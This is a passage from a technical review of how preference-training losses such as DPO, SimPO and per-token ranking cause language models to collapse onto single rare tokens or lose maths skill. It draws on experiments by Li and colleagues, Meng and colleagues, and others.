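The gain can rise steadily while the model's text hardly changes, until a little more training makes the stray token dominant. Real runs had a similar threshold. In the nine collapsing models that Li and colleagues measured every 50 steps, the token that became dominant typically went from being the top choice at under 10% of rejected positions to most of them within 100 to 300 steps. In seven of the nine, that token was already among the eight that the offset raised most before it became dominant, in one case 1,200 steps earlier.

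If the offset were the only change, a dose above one would be necessary by definition. But a trained model's hidden states also contain the residual, which could have lifted a token by itself but didn't in these runs. Li and colleagues took 510 snapshots during training, and the winning token never led at most rejected positions while the median dose was below one. At the first snapshot after each takeover, the median dose was between 1.1 and 4.1.

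A dose above one was not enough to cause collapse, however. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median dose reached 2.75 for the word fragment "e", higher than in some models that collapsed. Yet "e" was the trained model's top choice at only 29% of rejected positions, compared with 83% for the winning token in Llama-2-7B and 80% in Llama-3.1-8B. The trained Llama-3.2-3B's samples stayed nearly as fluent as the original model's. The rejected responses had still lost more than 30 nats per token, but the probability went to ordinary tokens.

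The residual must have counteracted the offset at most positions in Llama-3.2-3B. It did so less in Llama-2-7B, where the offset alone would have lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 65 nats per token, but training as a whole lowered it by 21. It is unknown why the residual protected one model but not the other.

### Keeping, hiding, injecting and removing the offset

An offset that appears in collapsed models could be a by-product of collapse. Li and colleagues tested this by manipulating it in four ways.

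They first tested each part of the change alone. Adding only the offset to the original model's hidden states made the winning token the top choice at nearly every rejected position, more often than in the fully trained model. Adding only the residual rarely made it the top choice.

In another run, they trained Llama-2-7B while subtracting the offset from the hidden states before scoring the rejected responses, so those scores no longer fell as the offset grew. The offset kept most of its length but stopped pointing towards any token, and a well did not form.

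The most direct evidence came from injecting a trained offset into an untrained copy of the model. The winning token dominated the output on every held-out prompt, although no weight had changed. Random vectors of the same length did not have this effect. Half of the offset raised the dose above one and made the token the top choice at nearly all rejected positions, but a quarter was too weak. When only the part of the offset that pointed at the winning token was removed, the model still collapsed, but onto a different token.

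Finally, they removed the offset from the collapsed Llama-2-7B while it answered 60 held-out prompts. The log-probabilities in the table are per-token averages.

| Effect removed | Degenerate answers | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −13.37 | −65.01 |
| Only the boost to `textt` | 22% | −8.73 | −54.64 |
| Half of the offset | 0% | −4.70 | −39.44 |
| All of the offset | 7% | −5.34 | −24.98 |

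Removing half of the offset stopped the repetition and left a gap of almost 35 nats per token between chosen and rejected responses, so the model could still rank them. The model then continued text normally, but it was not a good driving assistant and didn't produce the required answer format, which it had never learned. Blocking `textt` alone was less effective because a rare Cyrillic token replaced it.

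These results are strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse in Llama-2-7B. The collapse doesn't seem to come only from token scores growing too large overall. When Li and colleagues added a penalty that shrank the overall scale of the scores 2.5-fold, 65% to 66% of the lost probability still went to `textt`, compared with 74% without the penalty. There is less evidence for the other models, because Li and colleagues tracked collapse in all 17 but ran the more demanding tests on only some of them.

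### Rare tokens with large output vectors

Several of the winning tokens are strange things for a model to repeat. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that vocabularies contain such tokens because developers usually build a tokenizer separately from the model, often from different text, so some tokens rarely or never occur in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo found these under-trained tokens in every model they examined, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Examples in Llama 2 include `_Mediabestanden` and `_Portály`, where the underscore stands for a space.

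At every step, pretraining raises the score of the correct next token and lowers all the others. A token that is never correct only has its score lowered, so the output vectors of all such tokens end up pointing in similar directions. Land and Bartolo suggest that the hidden state then carries a constant component that gives these tokens very low scores. An offset that cancelled this component would raise all their scores at once. Li and colleagues did not test this, but it would fit their finding that a rare Cyrillic token took the place of `textt` when they blocked it.

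An output vector's length matters as well as its direction. If two vectors point the same way and one is twice as long, the offset raises the score of the longer one's token twice as much. In the adapter runs on driving data, most of the winning tokens had output vectors in the longest 1% for their model. Most also never occurred in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens. This helps explain how a token can overcome a gap of 17 to 39 nats.

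In 13 of the models, the longest output vector belonged to a rare token. In Llama-3.2-3B, the longest vectors belonged to common word fragments. This may partly explain why the model did not degrade catastrophically, because an offset that favours common fragments probably damages ordinary text less than one that favours a rare token such as `textt`.

The number of under-trained tokens is a poor guide to how easily a model collapses, because one exposed token is enough. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 such tokens in Llama-2-7B, which collapsed at 1×. They confirmed 3,161 in Gemma 2B, but its successor Gemma-2-2B had not collapsed by 3×. They confirmed 2,450 in Qwen1.5-32B, and the later Qwen2.5 models collapsed only in the 3× or 6× runs. The comparison is rough because the models differ in version and size.

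Collapse may not require a rare token. With the same per-token score and pairs from UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B collapsed onto `Conf`, an ordinary token. When Li and colleagues updated all the weights instead of adapters, Llama models trained on UltraFeedback collapsed onto the space character. In both cases, the offset alone was enough to make that token the top prediction at nearly every position.

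### Why squeezing doesn't explain these tokens

Squeezing shifts probability toward tokens that were already likely, but the tokens in these collapses typically started 17 to 39 nats below the model's most likely token. A token 17 nats below is about 24 million times less likely, and squeezing should have made it even less likely.

The two results are compatible because the proof of the squeezing effect holds the hidden state fixed, whereas the offset is a change in the hidden state. Li and colleagues separated the offset from changes to the output matrix in runs that updated all the weights. The changed output vectors alone made the winning token the most probable at no more than 1.5% of rejected positions, while the offset alone did so at 98% to 100%.

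The offset more closely resembles the one-word experiments, where training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely because of the direction of the output vector for "Yes". Squeezing may still occur in the same runs. Llama-3.2-3B, whose lost probability went to ordinary tokens, looks closer to what squeezing would produce.

### Differences in timing

Much of the difference between these models is in when they collapse. Of the sixteen that had a 1× run, six had collapsed by the end of it. The other ten would have looked robust in a study that stopped there. Seven of those ten collapsed in longer runs, two had no run beyond 3×, and only Llama-3.2-3B survived to 6×.

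The onset figures are coarse. TinyLlama and the three smallest Qwen2.5 models had runs at 1× and 6× but none in between, so they might have collapsed at 3×, or even 2×. The first run for Qwen2.5-14B was at 3×, so that model could belong with the earliest group.

Even with that uncertainty, a model's family is a poor predictor of its onset. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct collapsed at 1×, while Llama-3.2-3B never did. Gemma-2-9B collapsed at 1×, but Gemma-2-2B had not collapsed by 3×. Vocabulary size doesn't explain the order either. Llama-2-7B and TinyLlama both have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, but Llama-2-7B collapsed at 1× and TinyLlama at 6×.

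In terms of dose, a model could last longer because its stray tokens start further behind, because their output vectors are shorter or point away from the offset, or because its offset grows more slowly. *ECHO* doesn't show how much each of these contributes to the order of the 17 models. Its doses also come from finished runs, so nobody has yet used them to predict before training which of two models will collapse first.

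The preference margin at which one token begins to take over differs between models. In 6× runs, it was 13 to 27 nats for OLMo-3-7B and 44 to 59 for OLMo-2-7B. Stopping training at 30 nats would have protected OLMo-2-7B but not OLMo-3-7B.

Some of the difference in timing may come from the learning rate, which was the same for nearly all the models regardless of size. In two Llama-2-7B runs that updated all the weights, collapse began when the learning rates of all the steps so far added up to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Li and colleagues used this total to predict that a run with a shorter schedule would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250. A higher learning rate can therefore make a model collapse in fewer steps. A model that collapsed at 1× might have moved further per step than one that lasted until 6×, and tuning the learning rate for each model could change the order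 in which they collapse.

Most of the 17 models were also trained with only one random seed. Li and colleagues repeated the main Llama-2-7B settings with two more seeds, and both runs collapsed onto the same token as the original, with an offset of nearly the same length. Raising the adapter rank from 8 to 128 changed when a well appeared but not whether one appeared. These checks make the Llama-2-7B result solid, but they don't show whether OLMo-2-7B would outlast OLMo-3-7B again with a different seed.

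The unusually small beta limits how far these results generalize more than the driving data do. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed on UltraFeedback with the same kind of per-token loss, but ordinary DPO caused no collapse in Llama-2-7B even at 3×. The onset times in the table therefore apply to models under very strong optimization pressure and may not carry over to the losses that developers normally use.

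## The same pretrained model trained with different losses

The 17-model comparison varied the model and kept the loss fixed. Li and colleagues also took a single model, Llama-2-7B straight from pretraining, and trained it with each of several losses on about 15,700 UltraFeedback pairs. Per-token ranking left it repeating one token after three passes through the data, whereas ordinary DPO caused no collapse even after nine.

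### How far each loss keeps pushing

A preference loss has nearly stopped pushing once beta times the margin reaches 5. Li and colleagues call the per-token margin at that point the loss's demand. In nats per token, the demands are

$$\text{Per-token ranking: }\frac{5}{0.12}\approx 42\qquad\text{SimPO: }\frac{5+1}{2.5}=2.4\qquad\text{DPO: }\frac{5}{0.1\times 182}\approx 0.3$$

SimPO's target margin of 1 is added to the 5. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, which averages 182 tokens in these pairs, so its stopping margin of 50 nats is only about 0.27 nats per token. Per-token ranking keeps pushing the margin up until it would total about 7,600 nats over a response of that length.

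In DPO, beta determines how much the model must widen the log-probability margin between chosen and rejected responses, relative to the reference model, to reach a given loss. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that beta also multiplies the gradient, so halving beta doubles the required margin but halves the initial gradient. The paper proposes dividing the loss by beta so that beta no longer scales the initial gradient.

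Li and colleagues varied beta to see when collapse begins. At a typical position in a rejected response, the original Llama-2-7B gave its top token a log-probability 17.5 nats higher than that of the token that eventually replaced it. Once per-token ranking required a margin larger than that gap, more than 95% of the lost probability went to one token.

### Outcomes for Llama-2-7B

In the table, 1× means three passes through the pairs and 3× means nine. The dose compares the offset's boost to a stray token with the gap that token must overcome. The last column gives the share of 300 unseen prompts on which a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the trained model's answer higher than the original model's.

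| Loss | Budget | Dose | Share to one token | Degenerate samples | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 1.92 | 97% | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with reference model | 1× | 1.91 | 86% | 99% | 26% |
| Per-token ranking with reference model | 3× | 4.53 | 89% | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO | 1× | 0.29 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO | 3× | 0.53 | 9% | 28% | 6% |
| SimPO, all weights updated | 1× | 0.33 | 3% | 0.7% | 10% |
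| SimPO, all weights updated | 3× | 1.29 | 27% | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 1× | 0.08 | 4% | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.12 | 4% | 1% | 66% |

SimPO at the base budget showed diffuse degradation. Fewer than 1% of its samples were repetitive or nearly empty, but the model wrote strings of unrelated words. Its offset was longer than the collapsed per-token run's (114 against 84), yet adding it to the original model lowered response scores by only about 0.25 nats per token, compared with 15 for the per-token run's offset. Adding SimPO's offset alone didn't reproduce the word strings, so something else causes diffuse degradation. Li and colleagues did not identify it.

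With three times the budget and all weights updated, SimPO did collapse. The leading token gained only 27% of the lost probability, so this run counts as collapsed because of its samples. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with 30% of samples degenerate at 1× the budget and 86% at 3×.

None of the ordinary DPO runs, which used the usual beta of 0.1, collapsed. The order in which the 17 models collapsed therefore shows how well they tolerate a loss with about 150 times DPO's demand, but it doesn't show which of them DPO would damage. Llama-2-7B was among the first to collapse under per-token ranking, yet DPO did not damage it. Li and colleagues report no DPO runs for the other 16 models.

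DPO still produced a shared offset, of length 14 at 1× and 44 at 3×, but the offset barely favoured any token. Raina (2025) independently argues that DPO works by nudging hidden states along a small number of directions. The algebra alone doesn't guarantee a shared offset. As *MetaSteer* notes, the DPO gradient has a fixed direction for one pair of tokens, but different examples contain different pairs. Only measurements can show whether their effects add up to a common shift.

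The 68% win rate is also less impressive than it looks, because a pretrained model has not been trained to answer questions and is easy to beat. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) found that preference training applied directly to smaller pretrained models brought little or no improvement. On maths problems, the pretrained model often replied with a word or a phrase even when asked to reason step by step, and a small amount of SFT fixed this. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that DPO without SFT often fails to beat SFT alone. Both papers describe a failure to improve, which is much milder than collapse.

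### Why a reference model didn't prevent collapse

Li and colleagues added a reference model to per-token ranking, which normally lacks one, but the model still collapsed and the dose hardly changed. The same happened on the driving data. This suggests that the reference model is not what protects DPO.

The reference model only adds a constant to each pair's margin, so lowering both responses' log-probabilities equally still leaves the margin unchanged. The loss keeps widening the margin until it reaches 42 nats per token. For a 182-token answer, a per-token beta of 0.12 corresponds to a whole-response beta of about 0.0007, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model is about 150 times weaker than in ordinary DPO.

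The demand of a length-normalized loss with a reference model can be quite ordinary at a higher beta. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small language models, lists a beta of 5.0 for such losses. Without an extra target margin, this beta gives a demand of 1 nat per token.

Demand doesn't explain everything. Li and colleagues lowered DPO's beta as far as 0.0003, which gives a demand of over 90 nats per token, but the dose never passed one. Demand is only the margin at which a loss would nearly stop changing the model, and a run may end long before reaching it. A tiny beta also shrinks the gradient, although optimizers such as Adam cancel much of this effect by rescaling their updates.

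Per-token ranking with a beta of 10 is also an exception, at the low end. Its demand is 0.5 nats, close to DPO's, yet it caused diffuse degradation. A low demand seems to protect against collapse onto one token but not against diffuse degradation. Unlike DPO, the beta-10 loss averages over tokens and has no reference model. Li and colleagues did not test these differences separately at that demand, so the reference model might still help against diffuse degradation.

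### SimPO after supervised fine-tuning

SimPO's published recipe begins with SFT, not directly from a pretrained model, so Li and colleagues also ran SimPO on the Llama-3-8B checkpoint that Meng and colleagues had fine-tuned on UltraChat. They used the official beta of 2.0 and gamma of 1.0, which gives a demand of 3 nats, and updated all the weights.

| Measurement | 1× | 3× |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the SFT checkpoint (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 63% | 34% |
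| Preferred to the SFT checkpoint (ArmoRM, a second reward model) | 65% | 33% |
| Repetitive or nearly empty samples | 1.3% | 0% |
| Improbability of samples under the SFT checkpoint (nats per token) | 1.35 | 3.86 |
| Unseen pairs ranked correctly (62% before training) | 67% | 75% |
| Length of the offset | 33 | 77 |
| Dose for `Conf` | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The model never collapsed, but after nine passes its answers were worse than before preference training. The repetition count fell to zero and so didn't reflect this decline, but the samples had become very improbable under the starting checkpoint.

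The good result at 1× agrees with other work. Meng and colleagues trained the same checkpoint for one pass through the full dataset, about a third more examples than in the 1× run. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 6.2% to 22.0% with SimPO, compared with 18.2% with DPO. They found that one pass generally worked better than two or three. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) applied SimPO to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, another fine-tuned Llama model, and tried demands from 0.8 to 3 nats per token. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 62.4, about a point lower than with DPO. Its maths scores also rose, from 76.0 to 81.8 on GSM8K.

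It is less clear whether SFT prevents collapse or only delays it. Li and colleagues measured how far three candidate tokens trailed the model's top choice before preference training. Relative to pretrained Llama-3-8B, SFT widened the gap by 22% for `Conf` and 10% for `Apache`, and narrowed it by 2% for `Sharper`. When they added the offset from the collapsed Llama-3.1-8B SimPO run to the SFT checkpoint, the dose was still 1.12, versus 1.27 for the pretrained model. Wider gaps alone should therefore only delay collapse.

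The offset was also smaller after SFT, where it raised no token's score by more than 4.3 nats, against about 18 nats in the runs from pretrained models. But the SFT run took only 1,107 steps at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷, whereas nine passes at Li and colleagues' standard batch size take about 4,400 steps, at a rate of 10⁻⁶. The accumulated learning rate (steps multiplied by learning rate) was therefore more than six times as large for the pretrained runs. Because this quantity predicted when Llama-2-7B collapsed under per-token ranking, the schedule could account for much of the protection that SFT appears to give.

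### Penalties on the offset and on likelihood

Li and colleagues' own remedy combines centering with a penalty on the offset. Centering keeps the offset out of the loss, as in the earlier Llama-2-7B run. The penalty applies to the offset's length, to how much it raises the tokens it boosts most, or to both. On the driving data, they also add a likelihood term, the same SFT term used in the refusal experiments.

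They compared this recipe with the likelihood term alone and with two other methods that limit the fall in probability. One was DPO-Positive. The other was N-DPO, which Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, designed to stop responses outside the dataset from gaining probability. N-DPO uses a length-normalized DPO loss and adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(y^{+}\mid x)+\bar\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)^{2}$$

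where π̄ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The penalty is zero when the two means add up to what they did under the reference model. The table shows Llama-2-7B after nine passes through the driving lists.

| Remedy | Share to one token | Degenerate samples | Unseen pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering, offset penalty and likelihood term | 19.8% | 6–12% | 95% |
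| Likelihood term only | 70.6% | 2.0% | 97% |
| N-DPO | 78.1% | 18.0% | 96% |
| DPO-Positive | 81.4% | 24.3% | 96% |

The share was 74% without any remedy, so only the offset penalty changed it substantially. The recipe also prevented collapse in Mistral-7B at 1× the base budget and in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at 3×. It was less reliable at 6×, where the version that worked best for OLMo-3-7B still left OLMo-2-7B cycling through families of related words.

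The other three methods mainly protect the chosen response, which is probably why they fail here. Suppose both responses start at a log-probability of −1 nat per token and the chosen one stays there. The N-DPO penalty is 0.46λ if the rejected response falls to −5, and only 0.48λ if it falls to −65. N-DPO therefore adds almost no further penalty for the large drops seen in collapsed models.

Judged by samples alone, the likelihood term did best, with only 2% of samples degenerate. The dominant token can go unnoticed in samples because it takes over after the answer ends, where the likelihood term has no effect. On UltraFeedback, too, the quality of Llama-2-7B's answers depended much more on the likelihood term than on controlling the offset.

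| Added to per-token ranking | Preferred to original |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| Centering | 20% |
| Centering and a penalty on favoured tokens | 17% |
| Likelihood term | 64% |
| Full recipe, likelihood weight 0.1 | 52% |
| Full recipe, likelihood weight 1.0 | 65% |

The full recipe only matched ordinary DPO (66% to 68%), which needs none of these additions. Li and colleagues recommend offset control for losses that are worth keeping despite a high demand. Their example is ranking longer lists. After this training, the model ordered unseen rejected driving responses correctly 82% to 92% of the time, while training on pairs tended to reverse that order. They found no such advantage on UltraFeedback.

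N-DPO did better under the conditions it was designed for. Im and colleagues trained two finished chat models and one SFT model on UltraFeedback for one pass. The N-DPO settings they selected had demands of 1.7 to 5 nats. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
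| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |

Part of N-DPO's advantage may come from length normalization, because the penalty added only 0.7 to 1.9 points in a separate comparison with length-normalized DPO. N-DPO also preserved other skills better than DPO did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on seven knowledge and reasoning tests fell by 3.3 points with DPO and rose by 3.0 with N-DPO.

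The SFT term was very useful for pretrained Llama-2-7B, but it cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate to about 4%. A likely reason is that UltraFeedback's chosen answers are better than what a pretrained model writes but no better than a finished chat model's own answers. The size of the drop is uncertain because Im and colleagues report two very different scores for this combination on the older AlpacaEval 1 (76.4% and 93.5%).

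They also found that displacement under DPO is concentrated in relatively few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats, while the most affected token in a response typically lost about 10 nats. This may be why models trained with DPO usually still write readable text even when the chosen responses lose a lot of probability.

These experiments are independent evidence that losses with low demands can work well after SFT. They don't test the claim that high demands cause collapse. The only direct evidence for that claim still comes from Li and colleagues' own work.

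### Better ranking, worse answers

Across 17 Llama-2-7B runs, higher ranking accuracy went with lower answer quality, with a correlation of −0.78 when Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the answers and −0.79 when ArmoRM did. The runs form two groups. The six that ranked at most 66% of pairs correctly all beat the original model in at least 52% of Skywork's comparisons, while the 11 that ranked at least 67% correctly all beat it in at most 26%.

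This pattern mostly reflects the choice of loss. The first group consists of the DPO runs and the runs with a likelihood term, and the second consists of the SimPO and per-token ranking runs without that term. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a small gain in accuracy makes any given model worse. Results for some damaged models also depended on the judge. For per-token ranking with all weights updated, the win rate was 24% under Skywork and 45% under ArmoRM.

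The SimPO run after SFT is better evidence because the loss and starting checkpoint stayed the same. Between 1× and 3×, ranking accuracy rose from 67% to 75% while the win rate fell from 63% to 34%. When Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's target margin, accuracy on unseen pairs also kept increasing, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. In Chen and colleagues' DPO runs, which had a similar turning point, the loss on unseen pairs was still falling when the win rate began to drop, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would have been too late.

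Li and colleagues' measurements suggest why. Answers were better when more of the lost probability went to the original model's ten most likely tokens (correlations of 0.74 and 0.87 with the two judges' win rates). The runs that were best at ranking answers moved the most probability away from those tokens.

A study that reports only ranking accuracy therefore can't show which loss produces the better model. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) repeated the SFT-then-preference pipeline and found that one of its 8-billion-parameter models ranked 2 to 4 percentage points more pairs correctly when trained with losses that don't use a reference model than with losses that do. In Li and colleagues' runs, a gain of that size could come with either better or much worse answers.

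The offset can give an earlier warning of collapse than ranking accuracy, because the token that later took over was usually already among those the offset raised most. This check requires only the starting checkpoint, the current one and a fixed set of responses. But Li and colleagues looked for the signal in completed runs, when they already knew which token to look for, and they report no false-alarm rate.

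The same check would not have detected the decline of SimPO after SFT, because no token came close to dominating. The offset grew from 33 to 77 in that run, but length alone is a poor warning sign, because it also tripled under DPO while the win rate barely changed.

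## Llama 3 and Gemma 2 trained with the same recipe

In 2024, Meng and colleagues released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with SimPO, and many users told them that the models had become worse at maths and knowledge tests. In response, they trained Llama at several learning rates and also applied SimPO to Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's finished chat model. Llama lost much of its maths skill at the highest rate, while Gemma lost none. They concluded that the two families' checkpoints might differ in some underlying property and suggested that others investigate it.

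Both models are long out of date, but the comparison remains useful because it covers three learning rates for each.

### Chat gains and maths losses

The table shows the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and MMLU. For the last two, Meng and colleagues used ZeroEval, a test suite that gives the model no worked examples.

| Model | SimPO learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
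|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Before training | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

At the highest rate, the only one that appears for both models, Llama lost 21.1 points on GSM8K and 6.8 on MMLU, while Gemma's GSM8K score didn't change and its MMLU score fell by 1.2.

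The models look much more alike when matched by how much their chat scores improved. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, Llama gained 18.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 1.5 on GSM8K, a drop small enough to be chance. Gemma gained 19.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 at 10⁻⁶. Llama could therefore improve at chat with little or no loss in maths. Its large losses came with the last doubling of the learning rate, which raised its chat score by 9.1 points and lowered its maths score by 19.6. Similar gains on AlpacaEval 2 don't prove that training changed the two models equally, since Gemma started from a much higher score.

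Gemma had less to gain from a higher learning rate, since its chat score was about the same at 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. It might also lose skills at a rate above the tested range. SimPO's developers warn that a rate of 10⁻⁵ can make models write incoherent or completely repetitive text.

### How much of the recipe was shared

Both runs used the same loss and the same method of building preference pairs. Each model wrote up to five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and ArmoRM, a reward model, ranked them. Each model trained on its own answers, so the pairs differed between runs. This keeps the data close to what each model would normally write, but an unusual feature of Llama's answers could have caused its degradation.

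The SimPO settings may also have differed. For the released Llama model, beta was 10 and gamma was 3, but the paper doesn't state either value for Gemma. Demand is the per-token margin at which the loss gradient nearly vanishes. Llama's was (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8 nats, well below the 2.4 nats of the SimPO runs that left pretrained Llama-2-7B writing unrelated words. So a low demand doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its skills, even if it helps to prevent collapse onto one token.

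An earlier Llama run is consistent with this. With a beta of 2.5 and a gamma of 1.4, the demand was about 2.6 nats, and the GSM8K score with five worked examples in the prompt fell from 68.7 to 50.7. In the later run, with less than a third of that demand, it fell to 55.7. The later run also had better preference labels, from ArmoRM instead of the weaker PairRM, so the small improvement may not come from the loss settings.

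DPO produced a similar contrast between the models. According to Meng, Xia and Chen's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, DPO raised Gemma's GSM8K score from 87.4 to 88.5 and lowered its MMLU score from 72.7 to 72.2. On data ranked by ArmoRM, DPO lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 68.7 to 54.5. But Gemma was tested without examples in the prompt and Llama with five, and the learning rates for the two DPO runs are unknown. The DPO scores therefore add only modest support to the claim that Llama forgets more.

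The model card also reports that Gemma's answers to the maths problems were about 14% shorter after SimPO, so the model kept its accuracy while showing less working. DPO barely changed the length of its answers.

### Lost skill or lost format

The released Llama model took both benchmarks in two forms, and the results are quite different.

| Test | Before SimPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, five examples | 68.7 | 55.7 |
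| GSM8K, no examples | 78.5 | 57.4 |
| MMLU, five examples | 67.1 | 66.5 |
| MMLU, no examples | 61.7 | 54.9 |

On MMLU, the model lost half a point in the usual five-example version, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters and doesn't require the model to write anything. It lost nearly seven points in the ZeroEval version, which asks for written reasoning and an answer in JSON, a strict data format. The model apparently still gave the right letter the highest probability about as often as before, so the larger drop looks more like a problem with reasoning or formatting than a loss of stored knowledge.

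Formatting is a plausible cause, because an answer that a program can't read normally counts as wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. SourcePulse's *SimPO by princeton-nlp*, a summary of the project's code repository, warns that the later Llama 3 models may have trouble producing structured output such as JSON, and attributes this to a combination of the starting model and the training settings. There are no before-and-after scores for structured output, so the size of the problem is unknown.

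Bad JSON probably doesn't explain the whole fall in maths, because the score also fell by 13 points in the five-example test, which doesn't require JSON. That test may also miss correct answers, because a program has to find the final number in the text. Meng and colleagues suspected a mismatch in chat formats, and they also found that a newer version of Llama 3's tokenizer sometimes adds a second start-of-text marker to the prompt, which can change scores. Someone could settle the matter by reading a few hundred of the answers marked wrong and counting how many contain correct working.

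The same model improved on other tests. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 51.7 to 63.9, and its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 61.0 to 66.6. The damage was therefore selective, and an average over benchmarks could hide it. The model's average on the six tests that Meng and colleagues used rose slightly after training, from 66.9 to 67.7.

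### Other starting checkpoints

Meng and colleagues also measured GSM8K in four setups they had tuned separately for chat quality. All of these scores are 5-shot.

| Starting checkpoint | SimPO learning rate | Before | After SimPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28.1 | 22.2 | 21.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40.5 | 35.3 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 46.3 | 31.5 | 38.7 |
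| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 68.7 | 50.7 | 49.8 |

Under SimPO, the two Llama checkpoints lost 15 and 18 points, and the two Mistral checkpoints lost 5 to 6. Llama 3 may be more fragile than Mistral, but the Llama runs also used higher learning rates. Learning rate is a weaker explanation for the two middle rows, where the rates were nearly equal but the Llama checkpoint lost almost three times as many points as the Mistral one. However, that Llama checkpoint trained on UltraFeedback answers written by other models, while Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on its own answers.

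Results for DPO on Mistral also depend heavily on the settings. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) varied beta in DPO training of a Mistral-7B SFT model. A beta of 0.01 worked fairly well on MT-Bench, a set of graded conversation questions, but other values did much worse, and some left the model below its SFT starting point. The training curves and the results on held-out preference data looked similar across the beta values. Meng and colleagues had earlier tuned beta and used DPO to raise a similar checkpoint's MT-Bench score from 6.3 to 7.3. MT-Bench has only 80 questions and separates methods poorly, so the exact ranking of settings is uncertain.

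Models descended from Llama 3 don't always lose maths skill either, even though Llama-3-8B-Instruct is vulnerable to it. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which is built on Llama 3.1, improved at maths when trained with SimPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on knowledge and reasoning tests rose when Im and colleagues trained it with N-DPO.

The pretrained versions don't differ clearly by family either. In *ECHO*, pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both collapsed within the shortest training budget. Gemma-2-9B-it may therefore have withstood SimPO because of its later chat training, or because the loss was much milder.

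### Protecting maths with an SFT term or a lower learning rate

Meng and colleagues tested several losses that include an SFT term. On the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct data, four such losses left GSM8K between 64.6 and 67.4, close to the starting score of 68.7. But those models gained only 1 to 5 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 14 for DPO. Their GSM8K scores may have fallen so little partly because training changed the models less.

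Adding an SFT term to SimPO in the later run raised its GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4. Halving the learning rate instead seems to be a slightly better tradeoff. That version scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K relative to the model before preference training, while the SFT version lost 4.6. The comparison is rough because the first loss was measured with no examples in the prompt and the second with five.

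An SFT term in the loss doesn't always prevent degradation. RRHF, an older ranking loss that includes one, lowered the GSM8K score of SFT-trained Mistral-7B from 28.1 to 4.8, by far the worst result for that checkpoint.

### A chat model and a distilled reasoning model

A more recent experiment compares two 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a finished chat model. DeepSeek made the other, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by fine-tuning a Qwen model on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model. In *Conditional Information Retrieval for Longitudinal Survey Harmonisation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained both models to name the concept behind a survey question. For a question about a child's allergy to bee stings, for example, the correct answer is "allergies; bee stings".

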